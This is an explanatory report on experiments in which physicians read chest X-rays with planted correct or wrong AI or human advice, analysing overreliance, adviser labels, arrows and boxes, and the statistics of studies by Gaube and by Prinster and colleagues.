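# How wrong AI advice affects the reading of chest X-rays by radiologists and other physicians

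## How a wrong-advice experiment on chest X-rays works

A chest X-ray is a flat grey image of the lungs, heart, ribs and diaphragm. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, tumours, broken ribs and pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. The review *Commonly Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2022) reports that it is the most common imaging examination in the world and that readers still make frequent errors on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now reads the same images and shows its findings to the physician. Physicians tend to do better with correct AI findings, but some follow wrong ones and make mistakes they would not have made alone.

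Researchers measure that harm by showing physicians X-rays with suggested readings, making some of the suggestions wrong, and comparing the resulting diagnoses. In this report, wrong advice means a suggested reading that the reference diagnosis contradicts. It may name a disease that is absent (a false positive) or omit one that is present (a false negative). Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance.

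### The film and the people who read it

X-rays pass through the body, so everything along their path appears at the same spot in the picture. Ribs cross the lungs, and overlapping shadows can look like a small round lump, or nodule. The heart covers a large part of the left lung. Radiopaedia's *Review areas on chest radiograph* lists the places where readers typically miss abnormalities: the lung tips (apices), the area behind the heart, the area below the diaphragm, and the bones and soft tissues. Most misses are errors of perception, in which the reader never notices the abnormality.

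Algorithms also miss more cancers in the places where physicians often miss them. The model in *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* found 73% of the cancers in its test set, but only 52% of those that overlapped the lung tips and 56% of those that overlapped the heart. A physician who hopes the software will catch cancers in these areas may be relying on it where it is least accurate.

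Radiologists specialize in reading chest X-rays, but someone else often acts on the film before a radiologist has seen it. At a community hospital in West Virginia, emergency physicians read the X-rays taken in the evening and overnight, and a radiologist checked them the next morning. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), in *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, counted 16,111 such readings over three years, 45% of them of the chest. The radiologists agreed with 93.5% of all the readings. Only two disagreements put a patient at serious risk, and both involved small pneumothoraces.

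At a hospital trust in Portsmouth, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, found 23,000 chest X-rays from the previous twelve months that no radiologist or suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed. Junior doctors told the inspectors that they had been reading X-rays without the training for it. The trust reported three serious incidents in which patients with lung cancer were significantly harmed.

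*Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (Rudolph, Fink and colleagues, 2021) compared how nine physicians in Munich read 563 chest X-rays from an emergency department. Three were board-certified radiologists, three were radiology residents, and three were residents from other specialties who worked in the emergency department. The study counted a finding as potentially missed when at least one board-certified radiologist had some suspicion of it and nobody in the resident group had any. For pneumothorax, the share of potentially missed findings reached more than 50% among the non-radiology residents, compared with roughly 20 to 30% among the radiology residents. The non-radiology residents also took more than twice as long. This measure is harsh because a single board-certified radiologist marking a finding "unlikely" was enough to create a "miss", and the study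 did not use CT scans to check who was right.

The 93.5% agreement in West Virginia is compatible with the misses in Munich because most films in a working hospital are normal or easy, while the Munich researchers deliberately included many films showing disease. Nearly all reading experiments do the same, so their accuracy figures are well below what a hospital would record in routine work.

The experiments call radiologists "task experts". "Non-experts" are physicians who read chest X-rays with less training, usually in internal or emergency medicine. The term refers only to this task, so a non-expert may be an excellent doctor.

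### What the AI puts on the screen

Typically the software marks the suspected abnormality on the film and adds a confidence score. The mark may be a box, a line traced around the abnormality, or a colour overlay called a heat map. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, used a commercial product that can show its findings as an outline, as a heat map running from blue for low confidence to red for high, or as both. It displays nothing below a confidence of 15%. Other heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output rather than showing the outline of a lesion.

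In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of the non-radiologist clinicians preferred a colour heat map, while 69% of the radiologists preferred a greyscale one. In interviews with radiologists in Thailand who use AI decision support tools daily, heat maps and confidence levels came up as the most useful outputs (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026, *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

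AI output can also be text. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 readings in live care for which a model had drafted the report. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes systems that show the physician no finding but use a priority score to reorder the worklist.

A missing mark can also be wrong advice. If a tool draws boxes only on films it classifies as abnormal, it gives a false negative by drawing nothing, and a physician who has learned to expect a box on abnormal films may be reassured by its absence.

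### From the case to the score

The experiment in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the steps well because it varied the advice and kept everything else simple. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States or Canada.

One research team began with cases whose diagnosis it could defend. A panel of three radiologists shortlisted X-rays from a public collection, and the team chose eight of them with a senior radiologist. It included some of the eight to test areas known to be hard to read, such as behind the heart. Other researchers require a CT scan of the same patient, which shows the chest in slices and removes most of the overlap between structures seen on an X-ray. Researchers can only be sure that the advice is wrong if the reference diagnosis is right.

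The team then wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the advice for each case, each with a list of findings and a primary diagnosis. The incorrect version listed plausible findings that would have supported the false diagnosis if they had been real. Six more radiologists checked that both versions were believable, because the experiment would show little if any reader could easily dismiss the advice.

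Every physician saw all eight films, each with a vignette (a short written patient history). Two of the eight, chosen at random for each physician, came with wrong advice, so the same film carried correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. If the same two films had always come with wrong advice, and those films happened to be hard, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the films.

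Finally, each physician gave a diagnosis by agreeing with the suggested one, agreeing with a slight modification, or disagreeing and naming another. The researchers scored agreement as correct only when the advice was correct, and disagreement as correct only when the advice was wrong.

Under that scoring rule, a physician who accepted all the advice without looking at a single film would score 75% overall, with 100% on the six cases with correct advice and zero on the two with wrong advice. A physician who rejected a wrong suggestion earned full credit even if the replacement diagnosis was also wrong, so the true harm from wrong advice could be somewhat larger than the score suggests.

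### Why the AI is usually simulated

Human experts, not an algorithm, wrote the advice in that experiment, and the researchers added a label telling the reader where it supposedly came from. Many of the experiments use simulated AI of this kind, where the researchers write the output and present it as a machine's.

Researchers plant errors in the advice partly because real errors are rare. If a tool were wrong on 5% of films, a researcher would need 2,000 readings to get 100 made under wrong advice, and the physicians doing the readings are busy and mostly volunteers. The drawback of planting errors is that physicians see far more wrong advice in experiments than they would from a working tool.

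*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used no planted errors. It used 20 CT-confirmed films and the actual output of a certified product, which shows a coloured box, a label and a score from 1 to 100. The study had 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments judge each film before and after seeing that output. On the films with a subtle pneumothorax, physicians had answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of those cases they ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's box. This shift was large and useful, but every AI output in the set was correct, so the study cannot show whether the same physicians would have been swayed as readily by a box on a healthy lung. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca state that they did not test how physicians behave when the AI is wrong.

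Researchers also simulate the advice because it gives them more control. A real algorithm's mistakes cluster on difficult films, as the lung cancer figures above suggest, and physicians do badly on those films with or without help. Comparing physicians' accuracy on films the algorithm got right with their accuracy on films it got wrong would therefore attribute to the AI some errors caused by the films' difficulty. With simulated advice, researchers can pair the same film with either right or wrong advice, and can change the label or the display while keeping the content the same.

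Simulating the wrong advice makes the experiment less realistic. A radiologist inventing a mistake will invent one that makes sense to radiologists, whereas an algorithm may make stranger mistakes that are easier to spot, or less striking ones that are harder to spot.

### Two numbers that both go by the name of "the drop"

Papers report that accuracy "dropped" with wrong advice, and they do not all mean the same comparison.

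The advice gap is accuracy with correct advice minus accuracy with wrong advice, in percentage points. The loss from unaided reading is accuracy without any advice minus accuracy with wrong advice, on the same or matched cases. Some experiments, including the one by Gaube and colleagues, have no unaided arm, so they can measure only the advice gap.

An invented physician, Reader A, reads 70% of films correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The advice gap, which is the difference between the two scores with advice, is 50 points. The loss from wrong advice, compared with reading without advice, is 30 points. The other 20 points are the gain from correct advice, so reporting the whole gap as harm would overstate the harm by 20 points.

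If a share p of the advice is correct, Reader A's overall accuracy is 0.9 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p), which equals the unaided 0.7 when p = 0.6. The aid therefore helps on average when more than 60% of the advice is correct, and below that Reader A would do better alone. In general, the break-even share is the loss from wrong advice (here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3) divided by the gap between accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5).

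Now add Reader B, also invented, who is better alone but responds to advice in the same way.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaided | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 40% | 40% |
| Advice gap | 50 points | 50 points |
| Loss from unaided reading | 30 points | 45 points |
| Gain from correct advice | 20 points | 5 points |
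| Share of advice that must be correct to break even | 60% | 90% |

Without an unaided arm, in which participants read X-rays without AI, researchers could not tell Reader A from Reader B, even though a mediocre tool helps Reader A and only a very good one helps Reader B. This matters when comparing radiologists with other physicians, because their unaided accuracies differ.

The break-even calculation is limited because it gives equal weight to a missed pneumothorax and an unnecessary follow-up scan. It also assumes that the physician's trust stays the same as the tool gets better or worse, and that the tool's errors occur on X-rays of average difficulty.

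Some studies include unaided reading but average the results over right and wrong advice. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 24 physicians read films with and without an AI system, and their average AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.874 with it. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) This is good evidence that the system helped overall, but gains on other films could have outweighed a loss on the films where the AI was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that researchers should measure assisted and unassisted clinicians directly, because a model's accuracy does not establish that physicians perform better with it. To measure the effect of wrong advice,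 researchers have to make the same comparison on only the cases where the advice was wrong.

How researchers obtain the unaided reading also matters. In the Turkish study, physicians answered first and saw the AI's output immediately afterwards, so they had already committed to an answer. When the advice is on the screen from the start, it can influence what the physician looks for. Researchers can also leave a wash-out period between two readings of the same film so that readers forget it. Hong and colleagues left at least a month.

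### Odds ratios and mixed-effects models

Many of these papers give their main result as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 and 40% accuracy means odds of about 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.5, although 90% accuracy is only 2.25 times as high as 40%.

The other tool these experiments often use is the mixed-effects model. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 265 physicians gave eight answers each. Those 2,120 answers are not independent, because a careful reader tends to be careful on every film. A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of wrong advice while allowing for differences between physicians, which keeps the researchers from overstating their certainty.

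X-rays differ from one another, as physicians do, but the statistical model in this experiment let the effect of advice vary from physician to physician and not from X-ray to X-ray. Its margins of error therefore show how much the results might change if other physicians read the same eight X-rays, and are a poorer guide to how much they might change with eight different X-rays.

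## Wrong advice labelled as AI or as human

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues tested whether physicians who distrust software check its suggestions more closely than a colleague's, and so catch more of its mistakes. They gave radiologists and other physicians the same suggested readings, some of them wrong, and changed only whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI or from a human.

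### One text, two advisers

The survey assigned each physician at random to one adviser for all eight cases. Some physicians read that the findings came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained deep-learning model, and others that they came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both advisers were fictitious, and both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". The researchers showed each physician only one name because someone who saw both might have adjusted the ratings to fit an existing opinion of AI.

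For each case, the physicians rated the advice, gave a diagnosis and stated their confidence in it. They viewed the X-rays in a web browser with zoom and contrast controls. The survey was expected to take 10 to 15 minutes, less than two minutes per case, and physicians were offered a raffle entry as payment. Most were young, with more than two-thirds of the radiologists under 35 and average experience ranging from 3.8 years in internal medicine to 7.2 years in radiology. The researchers acknowledge that less experienced physicians may rely more on advice, and that the online format may have made people read less carefully. Both would probably make the effect of wrong advice larger in the experiment than in a hospital.

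### Similar gaps, different levels

Gaube's team reports that radiologists performed 40.10% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and internal and emergency physicians 37.53% better. The wording does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative improvements. If physicians scored 50% with wrong advice, a relative improvement of 40% would raise their score to 70%, and an improvement of 40 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

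Accuracy with wrong advice can be calculated from the researchers' counts of how many physicians rejected both, one or neither of their two wrong suggestions. Of the 138 radiologists, 39 (28.26%) rejected both, 61 (44.20%) rejected one and 38 (27.54%) rejected neither. Together they rejected 139 of 276 wrong suggestions, so their accuracy was 50.4%. Among the other physicians, 17.32% rejected both and 41.73% rejected neither, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 37.8%.

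The reported improvements with correct advice are in percentage points. If the 40.10 for radiologists were a relative improvement, they would have scored about 71% with correct advice, and roughly 28% of them should have got four or fewer of the eight cases right, assuming that all radiologists were equally able and that their answers were independent. If the figure is in points, they scored 90.5% with correct advice, and the predicted share is about 4%. The paper reports 2.90%. For the internal and emergency physicians, the same calculation predicts 26% if the figure is in points and 67% if it is relative, and the actual share was 27.56%.

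| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Advice gap | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 80% | 72% |

Radiologists were 15 points more accurate than the other physicians when the advice was correct and about 13 points more accurate when it was wrong, so the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong advice was nearly the same in both groups. The 13-point difference has an uncertainty range of roughly 4 to 21 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

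The gaps can match while the groups differ so much because of how answers were scored. Physicians were scored as correct when they agreed with correct advice or disagreed with wrong advice, so the advice gap grows with their general readiness to agree. A physician who accepted all advice would have a gap of 100 points. One who tossed a coin on every case would have a gap of zero despite reading the X-rays badly.

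A better measure of skill is how much more often physicians accepted correct advice than wrong advice. Radiologists accepted 90.5% of the correct suggestions and 49.6% of the wrong ones, a difference of 41 points. Internal and emergency physicians accepted 75.3% of the correct suggestions and 62.2% of the wrong ones, a difference of 13 points.

In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a short article about the experiment, the researchers write that over-reliance was more pronounced among the physicians with less expertise. In the paper, they describe a general tendency to agree with advice that was "particularly true" of the same group. These internal and emergency physicians did accept more of the wrong suggestions than the radiologists, but they also rejected more of the correct ones (about a quarter, compared with about a tenth) and accepted fewer suggestions in total. They had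 more trouble judging whether the advice fitted the film, but they were not especially deferential to it.

The experiment had no group reading without advice, so it cannot show how much of the 50% and 62% acceptance reflects errors caused by the advice. The scoring may also slightly overstate the harm, because agreeing with wrong advice "with a slight modification" counted as an error even if the modification added the true finding.

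### What the null result for the label can rule out

Gaube's team found that labelling the advice as AI or human had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. The regression table shows whether the effect was close to zero or the experiment was too small to detect it.

The researchers fitted a logistic model, in which each coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.32 therefore means an odds ratio of e^0.32, or about 1.38. The coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

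| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Label: coefficient (standard error) | 0.32 (0.24) | 0.31 (0.18) |
| Label: 95% interval | −0.15 to 0.79 | −0.04 to 0.66 |
| Label: odds ratio and interval | 1.38 (0.86 to 2.20) | 1.36 (0.96 to 1.94) |
| Label × accuracy of advice: coefficient (standard error) | −0.29 (0.34) | −0.51 (0.31) |
| Label × accuracy of advice: 95% interval | −0.96 to 0.38 | −1.12 to 0.10 |

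These intervals are wide. Among radiologists, the odds of a correct diagnosis under one label could be 14% lower than under the other, or more than twice as high.

It is hard to tell which label went with more accurate diagnoses, because the main text does not state how the researchers coded their variables. Radiologists rated wrong advice lower, and their coefficient for accuracy of advice in the table of quality ratings is −1.00, so 1 must stand for wrong advice there. In the table for diagnostic accuracy, the same variable has a coefficient of +2.39. Either the researchers switched the coding so that 1 stands for correct advice, or the statistical model predicted errors instead of correct answers. The sign of the label's coefficient is ambiguous for the same reason.

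The model includes an interaction between label and accuracy of advice, so the label coefficient of 0.31 describes the label's effect for only one kind of advice, correct or wrong. The effect for the other kind is the sum of the label and interaction coefficients. The coefficient's standard error, 0.18, helps to identify which kind it describes. The internal and emergency physicians made 254 diagnoses with wrong advice, about 127 under each label, and got 38% of them right. The standard error for those diagnoses would be at least about 0.26. For their 762 diagnoses with correct advice, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.17. The coefficient therefore seems to describe the label's effect on correct advice rather than wrong advice.

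If so, the label's effect on these physicians when the advice was wrong is 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20, with a standard error of about 0.25. The interval runs from about −16 to +7 percentage points. For radiologists, the standard errors fit both possibilities equally well, but under either one the label could still make a difference of more than 10 points when the advice is wrong.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the label when the advice was wrong. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. The experiment had 138 radiologists and would have needed around 1,600 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the labels.

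Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 11 among radiologists under one label and by about 8 under the other. Among internal and emergency physicians, the figures were about 7 and 4. Wrong advice made correct diagnoses much less likely under both labels, and labelling it as human did not prevent this in either group. The data support that part of the paper's conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the label makes no difference.

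### Are some physicians "susceptible"?

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians as susceptible if they accepted both wrong suggestions and critical if they rejected both. By this definition, 27.54% of radiologists and 41.73% of the other physicians were susceptible. The researchers note that many susceptible physicians had fairly high overall accuracy. This is partly because of the design, in which anyone who accepted every suggestion would be 75% accurate.

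Two cases are very little evidence that "susceptible" and "critical" radiologists are stable types, or that a hospital should find the susceptible ones and train them. If all radiologists were exactly alike and each had a 50.4% chance of rejecting any wrong suggestion, about a quarter would reject both and about a quarter would reject neither by luck alone, just as about a quarter of people who toss a coin twice get two heads.

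| | Rejected both | Rejected one | Rejected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, observed | 28.3% | 44.2% | 27.5% |
| Radiologists, expected if all alike | 25.4% | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| Internal and emergency, observed | 17.3% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Internal and emergency, expected if all alike | 14.3% | 47.0% | 38.7% |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the variation between physicians in how often they rejected wrong advice. In both groups, the shares who rejected it in both cases and in neither case were each about three percentage points higher than chance predicts. This excess is not significant in either group alone, but pooled across the groups it has a p-value of about 0.05, so there may well be some real variation between readers. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between a physician's answers on the two wrong-advice cases. If that estimate were exact, most radiologists'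 true rates of rejecting wrong advice would lie between roughly 33% and 67%, which is far from a split between those who always follow wrong advice and those who never do.

The researchers also tested whether years of experience, attitude to AI, self-reported knowledge of AI and other measured traits predicted a physician's susceptibility. None did, and the researchers call for further research into what does. A simpler explanation is that a score based on two cases is mostly noise, which cannot be predicted. Giving each physician ten wrong suggestions would make the category meaningful, because only about one radiologist in a thousand would accept all ten by chance alone.

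Radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall across the eight cases (p = 0.003), as were those who identified more strongly with the profession (p = 0.042). Nothing the researchers measured predicted accuracy among the internal and emergency medicine physicians.

### Which films made wrong advice most convincing

Physicians did worse on all eight cases when the advice was wrong, but by different amounts. Both groups did well on Case 4 and badly on Case 6 with either kind of advice. The researchers suggest that overlapping ribs may have looked like a nodule to some physicians, and that the viewer's magnifying and contrast tools would have cleared up such confusion.

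Physicians' performance differed greatly between correct and wrong advice in cases 3 and 8. Diagnosing these cases required looking at two of the known blind spots, behind the heart and at the tips of the lungs. This makes sense because a physician who has not noticed the abnormality has seen nothing on the film that contradicts a plausible but wrong suggestion, while a correct suggestion directs him or her to the spot that would have been skipped.

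The result for any one case is rough, though, because only about 35 radiologists and 32 other physicians saw each film with wrong advice. The margin of error is around 17 percentage points. The main reason to believe the pattern for Cases 3 and 8 is that it agrees with what radiologists already know about blind spots.

### Lower ratings, same decisions

The label had no clear effect on diagnosis, but it did affect how radiologists rated the advice. After each case, the physicians answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The researchers averaged the four answers into a quality rating.

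Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it was labelled as AI advice rather than human advice (p = 0.001). They also rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice. Internal and emergency physicians rated AI-labelled advice 0.22 points lower, which was not a significant difference. They rated wrong advice only 0.40 points lower than correct advice, which fits their difficulty in telling the two apart.

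The researchers conclude from this that only the experts showed algorithmic aversion, a preference for human advice over a machine's, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. They analysed the two groups separately, as they had registered in advance, and found a significant effect among radiologists and a non-significant one among the other physicians. The two effects differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the difference is not itself significant. Radiologists may dislike AI advice more than other physicians do, or both groups may dislike it about equally.

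The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower than advice labelled as coming from a human, Dr. Johnson, but accepted both about as often. Gaube's team offers three possible reasons: the difference in ratings was too small to change a decision, the ratings did not reflect the physicians' real attitudes, or the physicians gave the answers they thought others would approve of.

The difference in ratings between the labels does not seem too small to have affected decisions. Among radiologists, wrong advice was rated one point lower than correct advice and accepted 41 percentage points less often. If ratings and decisions always moved together like that, a label that lowered ratings by half a point should have lowered acceptance by about 20 percentage points. According to the regression, acceptance of correct advice differed between the labels by perhaps 7 percentage points at most. The half-point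 difference therefore reflects something other than the physicians' view of the findings.

The lower ratings for advice labelled as AI may reflect attitudes to the source more than judgments of the findings. Two of the four questions concern the findings, and the other two concern the source. A radiologist who thought both sets of findings equally good, but scored CHEST-AI one point lower than Dr. Johnson on trust and on willingness to consult it again, would give it an average score half a point lower. That is almost exactly the difference the researchers found. However, answers to the four questions tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency, was at least 0.89), so radiologists probably did not judge the source and the findings entirely separately. Scores for each question would show how much each contributed to the difference.

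The survey also described both advisers as having the same record, so physicians who believed it had no reason to weigh their advice differently. A general dislike of AI could show only in the ratings.

Trust also affects decisions that this experiment left out. *From resistance to reliance*, a paper on radiologists' trust in AI, defines trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of the other party, and cites research in which trust strongly predicts whether people adopt a technology. A radiologist with little trust in AI may decline to buy it or never open it. In the experiment, the advice appeared beside the X-ray from the beginning, so participants could only choose whether to agree with it.

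Showing the advice from the start may matter more than whether it is labelled as AI or human. A physician who asks a colleague for an opinion has usually looked at the film already. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a physician who sees the advice first may anchor on the proposed diagnosis and search for features that support it. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals answered before seeing the AI's opinion, on tasks such as reading knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and heart tracings. They mostly made the opposite error, ignoring advice they should have used, and the AI improved their accuracy by only 2 percentage points. This contrast is what one would expect from anchoring, but the tasks differ so much from reading chest X-rays that the order cannot explain all of it.

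Gaube's team therefore suggests showing AI advice only on request, though they did not test this. They also found that physicians were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, and suggest that a tool that displays its own uncertainty might help when physicians already have doubts.

### The 2023 experiment, with correct advice only

In a follow-up two years later, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the same team recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians. They used the same eight cases, two advisers and wording, but all the advice was correct. This time they varied the display. For four cases, chosen at random for each physician, they added arrows pointing to the abnormality on the film.

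The analysis covered six of the eight cases. It excluded a normal film, which had nothing for an arrow to point at, and a film that had lost its arrows through a technical fault.

Physicians did better when the advice included arrows and when it was labelled as coming from AI. The odds ratio for the AI label was 2.10 (95% interval 1.22 to 3.59), but this applies only to advice without arrows, because the 2023 model includes an interaction between label and arrows. With arrows, the odds ratio falls to about 1.2 (2.10 multiplied by the interaction's 0.57). The result may therefore not contradict the 2021 experiment, in which the label had no clear effect. The interaction is not significant, so it is uncertain whether the label's effect depends on arrows.

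The label's effect was small in percentage points. Internal and emergency physicians scored 4.22 points higher with the AI label and radiologists 3.15 points higher, and neither difference was significant within its group. Effects of this size are well within the 2021 intervals. The two experiments agree better than their abstracts suggest. A small advantage for the AI label on correct advice is plausible in both, but neither experiment is large enough to estimate it precisely. The 2023 team had planned for 128 physicians in each group but had fewer in both.

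Arrows raised the scores of internal and emergency physicians by 5.66 points (p = 0.042) and those of radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.12). With arrows and the AI label, the internal and emergency physicians scored 86.8%, close to the 88.0% that radiologists scored when the advice carried Dr. Johnson's name and no arrows. Radiologists scored 94.6% with both arrows and the AI label, so they had little room left to improve. On the hardest film, the arrows appeared to help them too.

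These results don't show how physicians would handle wrong advice, because every suggestion was correct. A physician who clicked "agree" eight times without opening the films would have scored 100%. Better accuracy with arrows or the AI label therefore means only that physicians agreed more often. They may have agreed because an arrow helped them see the abnormality, or because they became more willing to go along with advice. In the second case, the same arrows and label would do harm whenever the advice was wrong.

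The researchers recognise that neither AI nor radiologists are always right. They chose correct advice to test an ideal case, and because they worried that errors among only eight cases would make the adviser look incompetent. They still argue that their participants relied heavily on any advice and would have failed to dismiss wrong advice too. They cite the finding that physicians in both experiments were about equally accurate when given correct advice without arrows (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.09 does not establish that two groups are equal, and groups that agree equally often with correct advice can still respond very differently to wrong advice. The 2021 results for radiologists and internal physicians showed that rates of agreement with correct and wrong advice need not move together.

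In the 2023 experiment, radiologists rated the AI's advice and Dr. Johnson's almost identically, 0.02 points apart. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings across the two experiments for the one situation both included, correct advice without arrows. Dr. Johnson received 5.28 in 2021 and 5.26 in 2023, while CHEST-AI received 4.96 and 5.28. The AI was rated lower than Dr. Johnson only in the 2021 experiment, in which both sometimes made the same mistakes.

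The researchers read this as evidence that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive humans, as experiments in other fields have found. One detail of the 2021 results fits this explanation. Nobody told the physicians which suggestions were wrong, so an error could lower their opinion only if they noticed it. About 72% of the radiologists rejected at least one wrong suggestion, compared with 58% of the other physicians, and the radiologists also showed the clearer dislike of the AI label. But the two samples were recruited two years apart rather than randomly assigned, and opinions of AI may have improved in the meantime. The researchers checked self-reported knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, and found no difference between the samples that would explain the change. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to a faultless or a fallible adviser, labelled as AI or as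 human, and neither experiment did that.

In the 2023 study, radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may see a matching AI reading as independent confirmation, because a machine presumably examines the film differently from a colleague. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, looks too small for a comparison between two groups of about 53 radiologists, and the test may have treated each radiologist's six answers as independent. The combined model, which allows for repeated answers, gives a label effect of 0.19 points across both specialties, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.39. If the effect is real, it is a concern, because the radiologists' accuracy did not rise significantly with their confidence.

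### Since 2023

No one seems to have published a repeat of the label experiment with wrong advice on chest X-rays in 2025 or 2026. Later chest X-ray experiments have mostly kept the AI label fixed and changed something else. In one that the Radiological Society of North America publicised, 220 physicians read eight films, all with advice from a simulated AI. In another, researchers changed what radiologists believed about the consequences by telling some of them that the AI's output would stay on record.

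*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, but it tested members of the public on X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet. Paid online participants saw a verdict above each image, "fractured" or "not fractured", labelled as coming from either an AI or humans. They pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. The advice was wrong on more than a third of the images. Each participant responded 392 times, far more than would be possible in any study of busy physicians.

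In one experiment with 46 participants, the human advisers were supposedly other participants. Labelling advice as AI or human had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with it. They accepted 82% of the correct verdicts and 26% of the wrong ones, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled as AI. In a repeat with 46 more people, the human advisers were supposedly trained radiologists, and the delay shrank to 47 milliseconds. Agreement differed slightly, but only for correct advice on unbroken bones, where people accepted 92% of the radiologists' verdicts and 88% of the AI's.

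van Maanen and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for "agree" and for "disagree" until one of them reaches a threshold, and then responds. In this model a person can be wary of an adviser by gathering evidence more slowly, by starting further from "agree", or by demanding more evidence before giving either answer. The data favoured the last of these. People set a slightly higher threshold for the AI, and gathered evidence at the same speed for both advisers. In the repeat the support was weaker, with probabilities between 70% and 83% that the threshold was higher for the AI in three of the four conditions and only 31% in the fourth.

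This plausibly explains how people can distrust AI advice and still follow it. Someone wary of the AI takes a little longer over its advice but mostly reaches the same answer. In the model, participants started out biased towards agreeing with any advice, and this bias was between 5 and 30 times as large as the effect of the AI label.

Its relevance to physicians is limited. The participants had no medical training, the researchers had picked the easiest fractures, and a message urged slow participants to answer faster. These conditions probably explain why participants accepted only about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, whereas radiologists had accepted half of the wrong suggestions on chest films chosen partly for their difficulty. The researchers also did not ask whether participants believed the labels, although up to 95% of participants in their similar studies did. They call the effects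 small and ask for replication.

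## Boxes against example images

In 2022 a team led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, labelled all the advice as AI and varied the explanation that came with it. Some physicians saw a box on the film around the suspected abnormality. Others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease, with text explaining that the AI had found the two films similar.

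*Radiology* published the results in November 2024. RSNA's press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), opens by warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points out a specific area of an X-ray. The evidence is weaker than the warning suggests. Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, physicians did very badly whether they saw boxes or example images.

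### A pretend assistant called ChestAId

Prinster's team recruited physicians practising in the United States and paid each with a $10 gift card. It excluded 54 of the 274 who started for failing attention checks. Of the remaining 220, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, who are still in specialist training, and half had been in practice for three years or less.

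The instructions described ChestAId, which did not exist, as a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts. The eight films and most of the advice came from the 2021 label experiment, and again each physician received wrong advice on two films chosen at random. Three radiologists on the new team drew the boxes and picked the example images.

For each case, the physician read a short patient history and had to open the X-ray in a viewer. The AI's advice appeared only when the physician chose to continue. The physician could then accept the suggestion unchanged, modify its text, or reject it and write a new diagnosis. The team counted a reading as correct only if the final diagnosis was right.

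Prinster's team calls the box a "local" explanation, because it concerns the film being read, and the example image a "global" one, because it shows how the tool works in general. Researchers do not use these terms consistently, so "box" and "example image" are clearer. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a paper on breast cancer care, classifies explanations based on typical examples as local.

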